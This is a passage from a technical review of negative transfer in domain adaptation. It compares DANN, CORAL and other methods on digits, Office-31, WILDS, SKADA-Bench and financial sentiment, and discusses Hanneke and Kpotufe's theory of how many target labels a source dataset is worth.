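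Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on four pairs of digit datasets and tracked its accuracy on the target during training. Target accuracy rose sharply within ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline was stronger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS. Searching longer for features that fool the discriminator seems to make the target classifier worse.

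Label shift probably doesn't fully explain the decline in the four unmodified pairs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that the standard datasets are fairly balanced, which makes the lower bound very small. Adversarial training is also unstable, and a swap of classes like the one in the one-dimensional example can happen without label shift. The case for label shift is stronger in the artificial tasks. Tachet des Combes and colleagues made 100 of these by taking random subsets of the classes in MNIST or USPS, and the version of DANN that corrects for class proportions beat ordinary DANN on all 100. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the label distributions.

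### When the source labels are correct

Wang and colleagues' results on covariate shift are the main evidence that differences between source and target images alone need not do harm. They used the webcam pictures of Office-31 as the source and the SLR pictures as the target, and distorted source images but left the source labels unchanged. The table gives each method's accuracy with the source data and without it, the latter calculated from the reported gaps. In the first setting, they distorted 70% of the source images and gave the methods 10% of the target labels. In the second, they distorted all the source images and gave the methods 30% of the target labels.

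| Method | First setting, with source | First setting, without | Second setting, with source | Second setting, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 81.2% | 51.9% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| DANN | 83.0% | 52.2% | 86.1% | 79.6% |
| GTA | 85.5% | 52.0% | 88.1% | 80.1% |

Distorted source images added between 6 and 34 points when their labels were correct. This fits the theory, because a low joint error is still possible when only the appearance changes. The result changes with random labels. On the same pair with 30% of the target labels, DANN's gap was +1.8 when Wang and colleagues corrupted both images and labels at a rate of 0.7, and +8.2 at a rate of 0.9.

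Covariate shift can still do harm. The webcam and SLR pictures are so alike that Pei and colleagues' source-only ResNet classified 99.3% of the SLR pictures correctly, and Wang and colleagues chose the pair for its similarity. Their networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, so they could probably recognise many distorted objects from the start. In the digit experiments, MCD lost at least 41 points on SVHN when Berthelot and colleagues added MNIST-M as a source, even though all of those source labels were correct.

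Correct labels remove one cause of a high joint error, but a feature extractor can still swap classes or discard information the target classifier needs. A large difference in appearance probably makes both more likely. A network that misclassifies most target images at the start of training has little to guide it towards the right match between source and target classes.

### What the bounds do not prove

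Neither theorem compares an aligned model with a target-only learner. When β is large, the upper bound of Ben-David and co-workers does not guarantee a small target error, but an algorithm could still classify the target well.

The lower bound guarantees errors only on the two domains combined. In the 50/50 and 90/10 case, a classifier could satisfy it by misreading 40% of the photographs and none of the scans. Unsupervised training tends to put the errors on the scans instead, because all the labels come from the photographs. In semi-supervised adaptation, the labelled scans counteract this tendency, but the theorem doesn't determine which effect is stronger. It also doesn't determine how far alignment goes in a real training run, which balances the alignment loss against the classification loss.

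Even when the error falls entirely on the target, transfer is negative only if the aligned model does worse than one trained without the source. Suppose that alignment caps target accuracy at 60%. On digits, FixMatch+ trained without a source averaged 51.5% with one label per class and 98.3% with ten. The aligned model could beat the first result but would fall at least 38 points short of the second. Whether transfer is negative therefore depends on how much a learner can gain from the target labels without the source. That depends on sample sizes, which these bounds do not address.

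The experiments with unequal classes also don't show whether adaptation does worse than training on the target alone, because Zhao, Imani, Tachet des Combes and their colleagues all compare DANN with a source-only model. Imani and colleagues tuned every method on 100 labelled target images for each pair of digits. A two-digit classifier trained on just those images, about 50 per digit, could have been respectable and might well have beaten DANN's 47.3%.

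## How much shift, and how many target labels, before the source stops helping?

The same source can help with 25 target labels and hurt with 125, so there is no single amount of shift at which transfer becomes negative. Wang and colleagues showed this most directly by varying the shift and the number of target labels together for one algorithm, DANN.

### Varying both at once

Wang and colleagues used the Amazon product pictures in Office-31 as the source and the SLR pictures of the same 31 kinds of object as the target. They distorted the source images and randomised the source labels at the same rate of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They used half of the target pictures for training and revealed the labels of 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of that half. The SLR domain has only about 500 pictures, so the nonzero shares come to roughly 25, 75 and 125 labels, or about four per class at most.

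The table gives the negative transfer gap in each case, where a positive number means the source hurt. The last column is the accuracy of DANN without the source, calculated from the gaps and averaged over each row.

| Target labels | No corruption | Rate 0.3 | Rate 0.7 | Rate 0.9 | Accuracy without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 | 3% |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 | 51% |
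| 30% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 | 79% |
| 50% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 | 89% |

With 10% of the target labels, the source becomes harmful at a corruption rate between 0.3 and 0.7. With 50%, even an uncorrupted source is harmful. With no target labels, the source helps at every corruption rate, because the target-only baseline performs at chance.

In the first column, the source is the same set of clean Amazon pictures in every row. Going from 10% to 50% of the labels raised DANN's accuracy by only six points, from 78.6% to 84.5%, but raised the accuracy of the version without the source by 39 points. As a result, DANN went from 28 points ahead of that version to almost five points behind it.

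Wang and colleagues point out that target labels also have an opposite effect, because they help an algorithm find what the two domains have in common. At a corruption rate of 0.9, DANN's accuracy rose from 12.9% without target labels to 65.4% with half of them. The gap at that rate fell from +28.4 to +23.2 as the share of labels went from 30% to 50%. Everywhere else in the table, more labels increased the gap.

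Wang and colleagues repeated the grid with webcam pictures as the source, which resemble the SLR pictures much more closely. Linear interpolation between the measured gaps gives a rough estimate of the corruption rate at which each source stops helping.

| Target labels | Amazon source | Webcam source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 50% | harmful without corruption | 0.48 |

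These estimates are imprecise because DANN's accuracy has a standard deviation of two to six points in most of the corrupted settings, so gaps such as +1.2 and −1.5 are ties. They also depend on the baseline, since DANN without a source is a weak target-only learner. Against a stronger one, both sources would probably become harmful at lower corruption rates.

### Benefits that shrink as labels accumulate

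Other studies leave the source as it is and add target labels. *The Last Mile to Supervised Performance* (Morales-Brotons, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024) does this for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The target is Cityscapes, with 2,975 training photographs of European streets, and the source is 24,966 computer-generated street scenes. The metric is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, computed for each class and averaged over the classes.

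The method combines consistency training with rounds of pseudo-labelling, and it can run with or without the source. Adding the source raised mIoU by 9.0 points with 50 labelled photographs, 5.6 with 100 and only 0.5 with 500. With the source and 50 labels, the method scored 64.3, compared with about 60.4 for 100 labels and no source. The synthetic scenes therefore saved the developer from labelling at least 50 more photographs, which is a lot of work when each has about two million pixels.

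The same study contains a simpler comparison in which the benefit turns into a loss. These are the scores of a network with ordinary supervised training and no use of unlabelled images:

| Labelled target photographs | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 2,975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 41.2 | 46.5 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| Source and target | 52.4 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 65.8 |

The source adds 11 points at the left end and lowers performance by 1.2 at the right. That loss is small and averaged over three runs, but it continues a steady trend.

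In speech, the source stopped helping much sooner. Zhou and Chen (2018), in *Transferable Positive/Negative Speech Emotion Recognition via Class-wise Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, used thousands of recordings of children's spontaneous speech to help classify the emotions in 535 recordings of adult actors, all in German. Their discriminator predicts domain and emotion together, so the encoder aligns positive speech with positive and negative with negative. With 12 labelled target recordings, the method scored 63% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing and 81% for training on the whole target set. It stayed ahead of a network trained only on the labelled target recordings up to about 50 labels when one half of the children's data was the source, and up to about 40 with the other half. A learner that also used unlabelled recordings might have caught up with fewer labels.

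Some sources still help a little when there are many more target labels. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of transfer between tables of data, measured the benefit of knowing how examinations in one table correspond to those in another. The benefit fell by about three quarters, from 0.069 with 64 labelled target rows to 0.018 with 1,024. These figures are averages, and the benefit on individual datasets often went up and down.

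Some sources never help. *Anchoring Motion, Refining Trajectories* (2026) tests models that reconstruct movement from brain signals. On one target dataset, a model pretrained on two other datasets and then fine-tuned did slightly worse than one trained from scratch, whatever share of the target data was available. Adding a source can also make results worse. On another target, with 10% of its data, the score was 0.454 with the best single source and 0.333 with two sources together.

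### The transfer exponent

The number of target labels at which the source stops helping ranges from a handful to more than 500 labelled images, and a way to predict it would be useful. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives a theory of how source and target sample sizes trade off against each other in binary classification.

Their main quantity is the transfer exponent. Choose a family of classifiers, and let the excess error of a classifier h be its error minus the lowest error that any member of the family can reach. Write 𝓔_S(h) for the excess error on the source and 𝓔_T(h) for that on the target. Then ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if, for some constant C and every h in the family,

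$$C\cdot \mathcal{E}_S(h) \;\ge\; \mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho}$$

The exponent ρ measures how fast the target error falls as the source error falls. With ρ = 1, the two shrink in proportion. With ρ = 2, reducing the source error by a factor of 100 guarantees only a tenfold reduction in the target error.

An example adapted from theirs shows where a large exponent comes from. Suppose the post office separates 1s from 7s by a single number between −1 and 1, and everything above 0 is a 7. The scans are spread evenly over this range. The photographs are spread evenly below 0, but above 0 their density equals the number itself, so they become rarer towards the boundary. A classifier that puts the boundary at 0.2 misreads 10% of the scans but only 2% of the photographs. Moving the boundary to 0.02 reduces these errors to 1% and 0.02%. The exponent is 2 because the photographs contain few of the ambiguous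 digits that would show where the boundary lies.

In the opposite direction, from scans to photographs, the exponent is 1. Transfer can therefore be easier one way than the other, as it was between SVHN and MNIST. A symmetric distance such as CORAL's covariance difference cannot capture this asymmetry.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best excess error that a learner can guarantee on the target is

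$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{n_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\; \left(\frac{d}{n_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}$$

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of labelled source and target examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The numbers β_S and β_T lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when the labels are less noisy. Because the rate is the minimum of two terms, one dataset sets it, and the other can improve the result only by a constant factor. When the second term is smaller, the source no longer improves the rate.

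### What is one target label worth?

When both domains have little label noise (β_S = β_T = 1), the two terms are (d/n_S)^(1/ρ) and d/n_T. If we ignore d and the constants, n_S source examples are worth n_S^(1/ρ) target labels. The table shows this conversion for the post office's 60,000 photographs.

| Exponent ρ | Target labels that 60,000 photographs are worth | Photographs per target label | Photographs needed to match 50 labelled scans |
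|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 1 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 1,533 | 39 | 354 |
| 2 | 245 | 245 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 39 | 1,533 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 3,834 | 6,250,000 |

The photographs are as useful as 245 labelled scans at ρ = 2 and 39 at ρ = 3, so they are a better dataset than 50 labelled scans at ρ = 2 and a worse one at ρ = 3. The two are equally useful at ρ ≈ 2.8. With 500 labelled scans that point falls to about 1.8, and with ten it rises to about 4.8. As in the Office-31 grid, the more target labels there are, the less shift the source can have and still be useful.

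Label noise also changes how many target labels the source data can replace. If the photographs have very noisy labels (β_S = 0) and the scans have clean ones, the exponent 1/ρ becomes 1/(2ρ), so even at ρ = 1, 60,000 photographs replace only 245 target labels. If the source is the cleaner domain, as when its data come from a laboratory, one source example can replace more than one target label.

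These figures are only illustrative, because ρ is not known for a neural network and a pair of image collections, and d is so large for such networks that the formula guarantees little. The theory also assumes that the best source classifier is among the best on the target. Otherwise ρ is infinite, and any number of photographs is worth only one label. Random label replacement, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, does not by itself violate this assumption, because the correct label remains the most common one. Their corrupted sources probably still contained useful information that DANN failed to extract.

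Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, derive a similar exchange rate for a different kind of shift, in which the inputs have the same distribution in both domains but the label probabilities differ. One of their examples is crowdsourcing, with many answers from the public and a few from experts. They assume that the two groups lean towards the same answer on every question, and that the public's lead over a coin flip is at least a constant times the experts' lead raised to the power γ. With a constant of 1 and γ = 2, on a question where 90% of expert answers are right, at least 66% of the public's are (0.5 + 0.4²). On one where experts manage 60%, the public may manage only 51%. The public's answers are then worth

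$$n_S^{\,\frac{2\beta+k}{2\gamma\beta+k}}$$

expert answers, where k is the number of input features and β now measures how smoothly the experts' label probabilities vary with the input. With β = 1, γ = 2 and two features, 60,000 public answers are worth about 1,500 expert ones. With ten features they are worth about 12,500.

A developer can also use an exchange rate to decide which labels to buy. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's low-noise case, reaching an excess error of ε takes about d/ε target labels or d/ε^ρ source labels. With ρ = 2 and d = 10, an excess error of 5% requires 200 target labels or 4,000 source labels, so source labels are worth buying if they cost less than a twentieth as much. An excess error of 1% requires 1,000 or 100,000, so source labels must cost less than a hundredth as much. Cheap source labels are therefore most attractive to a developer who needs a rough classifier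 quickly.

### When pooling fails and when it pays

The theory describes the best possible procedure, which ignores the source when it is useless, but simpler procedures do not. In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe give a minimal case in which pooling the two datasets fails. It has one possible input and two classifiers, "always positive" and "always negative". Every target example is positive and every source example is negative.

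In the post office example, suppose the only input is a 1 with a long upstroke. The 50 scans are correctly labelled 1, but American readers labelled all 60,000 photographs 7. A learner that minimizes mistakes on the pooled data chooses 7, because that makes 50 mistakes and choosing 1 would make 60,000. It then misreads every scan. A learner trained on the scans alone needs only one label to read every scan correctly.

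Fine-tuning also fails here. If the developer first narrows the choice to classifiers that do well on the photographs, only "7" is left, and no number of labelled scans can bring "1" back. Averaging the loss separately over each domain, as Wang and colleagues do for DANN, would produce a tie, so the scans would have to count for more than half of the total loss for the classifier to choose "1". The best weight differs for every pair of domains, and methods such as *When to Transfer* try to choose it from the data by deciding how many source examples to add.

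Pooling source and target data can hurt even when the same classifier is best in both domains. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that this happens when the source is much larger than the target and has noisier labels, because the noisy source labels then outweigh the few reliable target labels. Collecting more source data can therefore make a pooled model worse.

In other cases the combination is better than either dataset alone, and a few target labels make the source more valuable. In the earlier example, every photographed 3 has a light background and every photographed 8 a dark one, so the photographs alone cannot show whether to classify by shape or by background. If the backgrounds of the scans are random, each labelled scan has a one in two chance of contradicting the background rule, and the probability that at least one of five scans does so is 97%. The 60,000 photographs can then settle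 the details of the shape rule, which five scans could not do. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that only some problems allow this kind of gain. In linear regression with squared error, for instance, the best guarantee from both datasets is no better than the guarantee from the more informative one alone, apart from constant factors.

This suggests that a source can become more useful with the first few target labels, then less useful as more are added. An experiment with an unlikely source showed this pattern.

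### Random noise as a source

A source that helps may not contain knowledge about the target. In *Noise May Contain Transferable Knowledge*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 330 adaptation tasks in which the source and target had different kinds of features. One task used text tags from the photo site Flickr as the source for classifying images into eight categories, with three labelled images per category. When they replaced the text with random numbers from simple distributions, seven adaptation methods performed about as well as before. Across the tasks, neither the categories nor the features of the source examples had much influence on target accuracy.

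*Semi-Supervised Noise Adaptation* turns this observation into a method. For each target class, it picks a random point in a 1,024-dimensional space and draws 50 noise vectors around it. A small network maps the noise into the same feature space as the target images. Training teaches a shared classifier to separate the noise classes and pulls each target class towards the noise class with the same number. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by number of labels per class.

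| Labels per class | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 1.0% | 42.2% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 61.6% | 63.9% |
| With noise as the source | 1.3% | 50.0% | 59.5% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 66.5% |

Noise is useless as a source without target labels, because nothing connects noise class 17 to any kind of object. It adds almost eight points with four target labels per class, but under three with 20.

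The noise seems to help because it forms separate clusters. When every class received copies of the same noise vector, accuracy fell to 6.8%, compared with 42.2% without any source. Both kinds of noise are equally unlike photographs, so a measure of distance between the raw domains could hardly predict that noise with separate clusters helps and noise without them does great damage. The clusters probably act as fixed, well-separated points around which the unlabelled images can gather, which is much the same thing that semi-supervised learning tries to achieve by other means.

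Unlike the baseline in the table, the method uses the unlabelled images, so part of the gain may come from them. Adding the noise to existing semi-supervised methods is a fairer test. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, it raised FixMatch's accuracy from 69.4% to 79.3% after 20 epochs. DST, the strongest of the seven methods compared, gained less than a tenth of a point and stayed at 85.5%. Noise helped most where the learner was weak, as real sources did in the digit experiments.

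A gain from a real source is harder to interpret because using random noise as the source can also raise accuracy. The most informative comparison used ten kinds of object from Caltech-256, a general image collection, as the target, with four labelled images per class. Training on these labels alone gave 83.5% accuracy. Averaged over five source sizes, from 10 to 50 examples per class, adding noise raised this to 89.0% and adding real product pictures from Amazon raised it to 90.9%. Noise therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from the Amazon pictures. At most the remaining two points can come from knowledge of what the objects look like, and with ten source examples per class the difference was only 0.4 points.

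## Does the same failure appear on realistic data and with pretrained models?

Digits are simple images, and Wang and colleagues had to damage a digit source to bring out negative transfer. Photographs, medical slides and text are a harder test, and a method can fail on them in two ways. It can do worse than a target-only learner, in which case the developer should have left out the source, or worse than a source-only model, in which case the developer should have kept the source and left out the adaptation. Researchers have found the second failure on many kinds of realistic data but have rarely looked for the first.

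### Office-Home and VisDA: below the target-only learner

Wang and colleagues ran the six neural methods from their digit test on two larger image collections. Office-Home has about 15,500 images in 65 categories and four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. They used the first 25 categories in alphabetical order, with the photographs as the target and each of the other domains in turn as the source. In VisDA, the source was 152,000 synthetic images rendered from 3D models, and the target was 72,000 real images cropped from YouTube videos, covering the same 12 categories.

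The corruption was as heavy as in the digit test, so only about a third of the source labels were correct. The methods received labels for at most three target images per class, which is at most 75 images on Office-Home and 36 on VisDA. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy with the source, then the accuracy without it, calculated from the reported gaps.

| Method | Art → photographs | Clip art → photographs | Products → photographs | VisDA |
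|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 48.2% / 49.2% | 33.1% / 38.2% | 50.2% / 50.1% | 31.2% / 35.4% |
| Deep CORAL | 44.0% / 47.7% | 32.4% / 36.5% | 48.0% / 50.2% | 30.5% / 36.2% |
| DAN | 43.2% / 47.0% | 30.2% / 36.0% | 47.2% / 51.2% | 28.4% / 35.6% |
| PADA | 43.2% / 47.0% | 30.1% / 35.6% | 43.4% / 50.0% | 32.2% / 37.7% |
| DANN | 42.8% / 47.0% | 28.5% / 36.2% | 42.0% / 52.0% | 29.9% / 35.9% |
| ADDA | 41.4% / 47.4% | 25.2% / 38.7% | 43.2% / 50.4% | 28.0% / 35.3% |

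Training with the source data lowered accuracy in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. DANN classified 42% of the photographs correctly with product pictures as the source and 52% without them, a gap of 10.0 points. Deep CORAL and DAN had matched or beaten their baselines on the digits, but here they lost between two and seven points. Every network in the table started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so pretraining did not prevent these losses.

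These gaps reflect bad labels more than the distance between clip art and photographs. Wang and colleagues also varied the corruption rate from 0 to 1 for DANN with product pictures as the source. At low rates DANN did better with the source than without it, but it fell behind as the rate rose. When they held the rate at 0.2 and added target labels, the version without the source eventually overtook the version with it. So clean product pictures are a useful source when target labels are few, and no developer would knowingly use a dataset in which two thirds of the labels are wrong.

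The baselines are easy to beat, however. Without the source, the six methods reached only 35% to 38% on VisDA. A learner that made better use of the unlabelled photographs might have beaten all six by a wider margin.

There is therefore little evidence that an undamaged, realistic source can make a method do worse than its target-only version. The main evidence is two results. On Office-31 with half of the target labels revealed, clean Amazon pictures lowered DANN's score by 4.6 points. Synthetic street scenes lowered a segmentation network's score by 1.2 points once it had all the target labels.

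### When more source data lowers accuracy

In *Does Source Data Harm Adaptation?*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a related finding for semi-supervised domain adaptation with shallow methods, which work on precomputed features. Adding source training data often lowered accuracy, an effect they call source-induced degradation.

Source-induced degradation can occur without negative transfer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the post office's classifier reaches 70% accuracy with no photographs, 80% with 500 and 76% with 5,000. The extra 4,500 photographs lower accuracy, but the classifier still does better with all 5,000 than with none. If accuracy kept falling as photographs were added and dropped below 70%, that would be negative transfer.

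Luo and colleagues' method learns separate sets of basic patterns for the source and the target, so it can adjust the weight of each domain. It beat other shallow methods on 53 of 60 tasks. This fits Hanneke and Kpotufe's theory, in which a large source dataset outweighs a few reliable target labels when a learner simply pools the two.

Another possible cause is that alignment can match target data with source data of the wrong classes. Yu and Lin (2023) point out in *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Source Label Adaptation* that this can still happen with semi-supervised methods. A few target labels reduce the risk but evidently do not remove it.

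### WILDS: below the source-only model

The most thorough test of unsupervised adaptation on realistic shifts is *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). WILDS is a collection of datasets whose domains differ for practical reasons, such as images coming from different hospitals, countries or years. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, then compared adaptation methods with a source-only model, which is trained only on the labelled source data.

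Four of the datasets show how the results vary:

- Camelyon17 contains patches of lymph node tissue, and the task is to recognise tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied no training labels.
- FMoW contains satellite images, and the task is to classify land use after 2013 with labels from before 2013. The score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.
- PovertyMap asks for the wealth of an area from its satellite image, in countries without labels. The score is the correlation with the true figure, in urban or rural areas, whichever is worse.
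- OGB-MolPCBA asks how small molecules behave in laboratory tests, and the target molecules have different basic structures from the source molecules. The score is average precision.

Brackets in the table show standard deviations over repeated runs. A dash means that the method does not apply or that Sagawa and colleagues did not run it.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | PovertyMap | OGB-MolPCBA |
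|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 0.49 (0.06) | 28.3 (0.1) |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | 34.1 (0.6) | 0.36 (0.08) | 26.6 (0.2) |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | 34.6 (1.7) | 0.33 (0.10) | 20.4 (0.8) |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 (8.2) | 33.7 (0.2) | – | 19.7 (0.1) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) | 0.30 (0.11) | – |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 0.42 (0.11) | 27.5 (0.1) |
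| SwAV pre-training | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 0.45 (0.05) | – |

CORAL, DANN, pseudo-labelling and FixMatch all did worse than the source-only model on every dataset where they were run. However, the differences for CORAL and DANN on FMoW are well within the noise, as is CORAL's drop on Camelyon17. DANN's 13.6-point drop on Camelyon17 is about two standard errors even if each figure comes from only three runs, so it is probably real. The drop is clearest on the molecule data, where DANN lost almost eight points and results barely varied between runs.

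Noisy Student and SwAV helped on both image classification tasks with unlabelled target data. Noisy Student was the method most hurt by source data in the digit experiments, but the baseline there was target-only training, whereas here it is a source-only model. SwAV pretrains a network on unlabelled images by making it assign different views of one image to the same cluster, then fine-tunes it on the labelled source. It has no loss that pushes source and target features together.

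Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the timing of the pseudo-labels explains why Noisy Student succeeded and FixMatch failed. FixMatch produces pseudo-labels from the first training step, when the model still makes many mistakes on the new hospital's slides, whereas Noisy Student finishes training its teacher before using it to produce any.

Poor implementation probably doesn't explain the failures. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same code on a standard test of adaptation from photographs to sketches, where every method except CORAL beat the source-only model. They also tuned each method by random search on labelled examples from a separate domain, such as another hospital, which is more help than many developers would have.

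The comparison depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. All the Camelyon17 figures in the table come from training with random changes to the images, including colour changes that imitate differences in staining between hospitals. Without these changes, the source-only model scored 70.8%. Against that weaker baseline, CORAL would have seemed to gain seven points and FixMatch would have tied.

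On the remaining four datasets, no method clearly improved on the source-only model. In the dataset of wildlife photographs from camera traps, the unlabelled images came from different cameras than the target images, so the methods could not adapt to the target directly. CORAL's score there fell from 32.2 to 27.9. On wheat-head detection in field photographs, pseudo-labelling lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 42.7%. On the two text datasets, online comments and product reviews, most methods scored within a point or two of the source-only model.

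### SKADA-Bench: tuning without target labels

Developers who adapt a model without target labels also have to choose its settings without them, but published results often ignore this constraint. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) chose every method's settings using scores that need no target labels. They tested 20 shallow methods on 51 pairs of domains from eight real datasets of images, text, tabular data and brain signals. The table shows the accuracy of some of these methods, with their average rank in the last column (lower is better).

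| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | MNIST/USPS | News groups | Amazon reviews | Mushrooms | Phishing | Brain signals | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 10.66 |
| LinOT | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 4.06 |
| CORAL | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 5.08 |
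| EntOT | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 9.40 |
| MapOT | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 10.21 |

| Fully labelled ceiling | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 1.55 |

LinOT, MapOT and EntOT are based on optimal transport, which maps the source points onto the target points with as little total movement as possible. LinOT allows only a linear map, while the other two can move each point separately.

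The two simplest corrections in the table, LinOT and CORAL, never fell below the source-only model on any of the eight datasets. Seven of the 20 methods had a worse average rank than the source-only model. TCA came last, with an accuracy of 2% on Office-Home. EntOT's effect varied by dataset, with a gain of 24 points on news groups and a loss of eight on Amazon reviews. Lalou and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in class proportions between the source and target reviews, which force errors under exact matching.

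CORAL can also fail under label shift. On artificial data where only the class proportions differed, its accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the source-only model. It may have done well on the real datasets partly because their label shift is mild.

Lalou and colleagues also tested neural methods on four of the datasets. On the three image datasets, DANN beat its source-only network by one to five points. On the brain signals, it scored 0.41 and the source-only network 0.54. Two other neural methods scored about as low as DANN, while LinOT reached 0.61 on features experts had designed for such signals. Each person in that dataset supplied only a few hundred recordings, too few for a discriminator to learn much from. The neural results come from a single split of the data, so small differences mean little, but DANN's 13-point loss on the brain signals is large.

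### Frozen language models and financial text

Pretrained models change the problem, because the network may already have learned about the target domain before adaptation starts. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* using sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They kept the weights of pretrained language models fixed and trained only a small network on top. The labelled source was about 72,000 restaurant and product reviews, and the two targets were film reviews and sentences from financial news.

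Adaptation barely helped on film reviews. Source-only models already scored between 0.86 and 0.93, and no alignment loss, alone or in combination, raised any model's score by more than 0.003. Several lowered it by 0.01 or 0.02.

The effects were larger on financial news. The table shows macro F1, which averages the performance on positive and negative sentences. Three of the models are versions of Qwen3-Embedding, a general-purpose model, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. FinBERT is a much smaller model with additional pretraining on financial text. MMD is the distance measure DAN uses. The contrastive loss pulls source examples of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart.

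| Added loss | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source-only) | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

DANN raised the smallest model's score from 0.309 to 0.389 but lowered FinBERT's from 0.902 to 0.796. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' features. The small general model places financial sentences far from reviews, so bringing the two closer can help. FinBERT's features capture details of financial language that also let a discriminator identify financial sentences, so gradient reversal trains the small network on top of FinBERT to discard those details.

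The explanation is plausible, but the data barely support it. The financial test set has 93 sentences, so FinBERT's drop in score amounts to about ten of them. All figures except those for the largest model come from a single run. The largest model's standard deviation over three runs was as high as 0.118, which is more than FinBERT's drop. The small model's gain is also less impressive than it looks. About 61% of the sentences are positive, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would score about 0.38, and the small model did no better than that with DANN alone. The 0.637 it reached with DANN and MMD together is a real improvement if repeat runs confirm it.

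The order of training may matter more than the choice of loss. When Tran and colleagues adapted the largest Qwen3 model to film reviews and then to finance, using all three losses, it scored 0.944 on financial news. When they trained it on finance from the start with the same three losses, it scored 0.428.

Some independent evidence suggests that adaptation can degrade what a model learned earlier. *Incorporating Pre-training Data Matters in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) attributes part of the target error to the gradual loss of pretrained knowledge during adaptation, and proposes treating the pretraining data as a third domain. A lightly fine-tuned source-only model may therefore be hard to beat because it has lost less of that knowledge.

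### Adapting without the source data

Source data can also add less during adaptation when the pretrained model is strong. Source-free methods start from a model trained on the source but adapt it with unlabelled target data alone. *COSMO* (2026) does this with guidance from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. It reached 88.4% on Office-Home and 92.0% on VisDA, more than a percentage point above the best methods that used the source data and a CLIP model of the same size.

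This changes the baseline for unsupervised adaptation, though the source is still useful because the starting model learned from it. CLIP can compare an image with the names of the classes, so a developer with no target labels has an alternative to the source that performs far above chance. The negative transfer gap, previously almost meaningless in unsupervised adaptation, is therefore worth measuring.

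Source-free adaptation has its own failures, and *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* reports many of them. It starts with five detectors, each trained on one method of forging faces, and adapts them to a forgery method they have never seen. The baseline averages the predictions of the five unadapted detectors. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random fake face as more suspicious than a random real one, so 50% is chance.

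Across 18 forgery methods, the unadapted average scored 85.7%, and only one of the seven existing adaptation methods compared had a higher mean, at 87.1%. When four of the five detectors came from forgery categories other than the target's, all seven adaptation methods scored below the unadapted average of 76.0%, with means between 60.5% and 73.3%.

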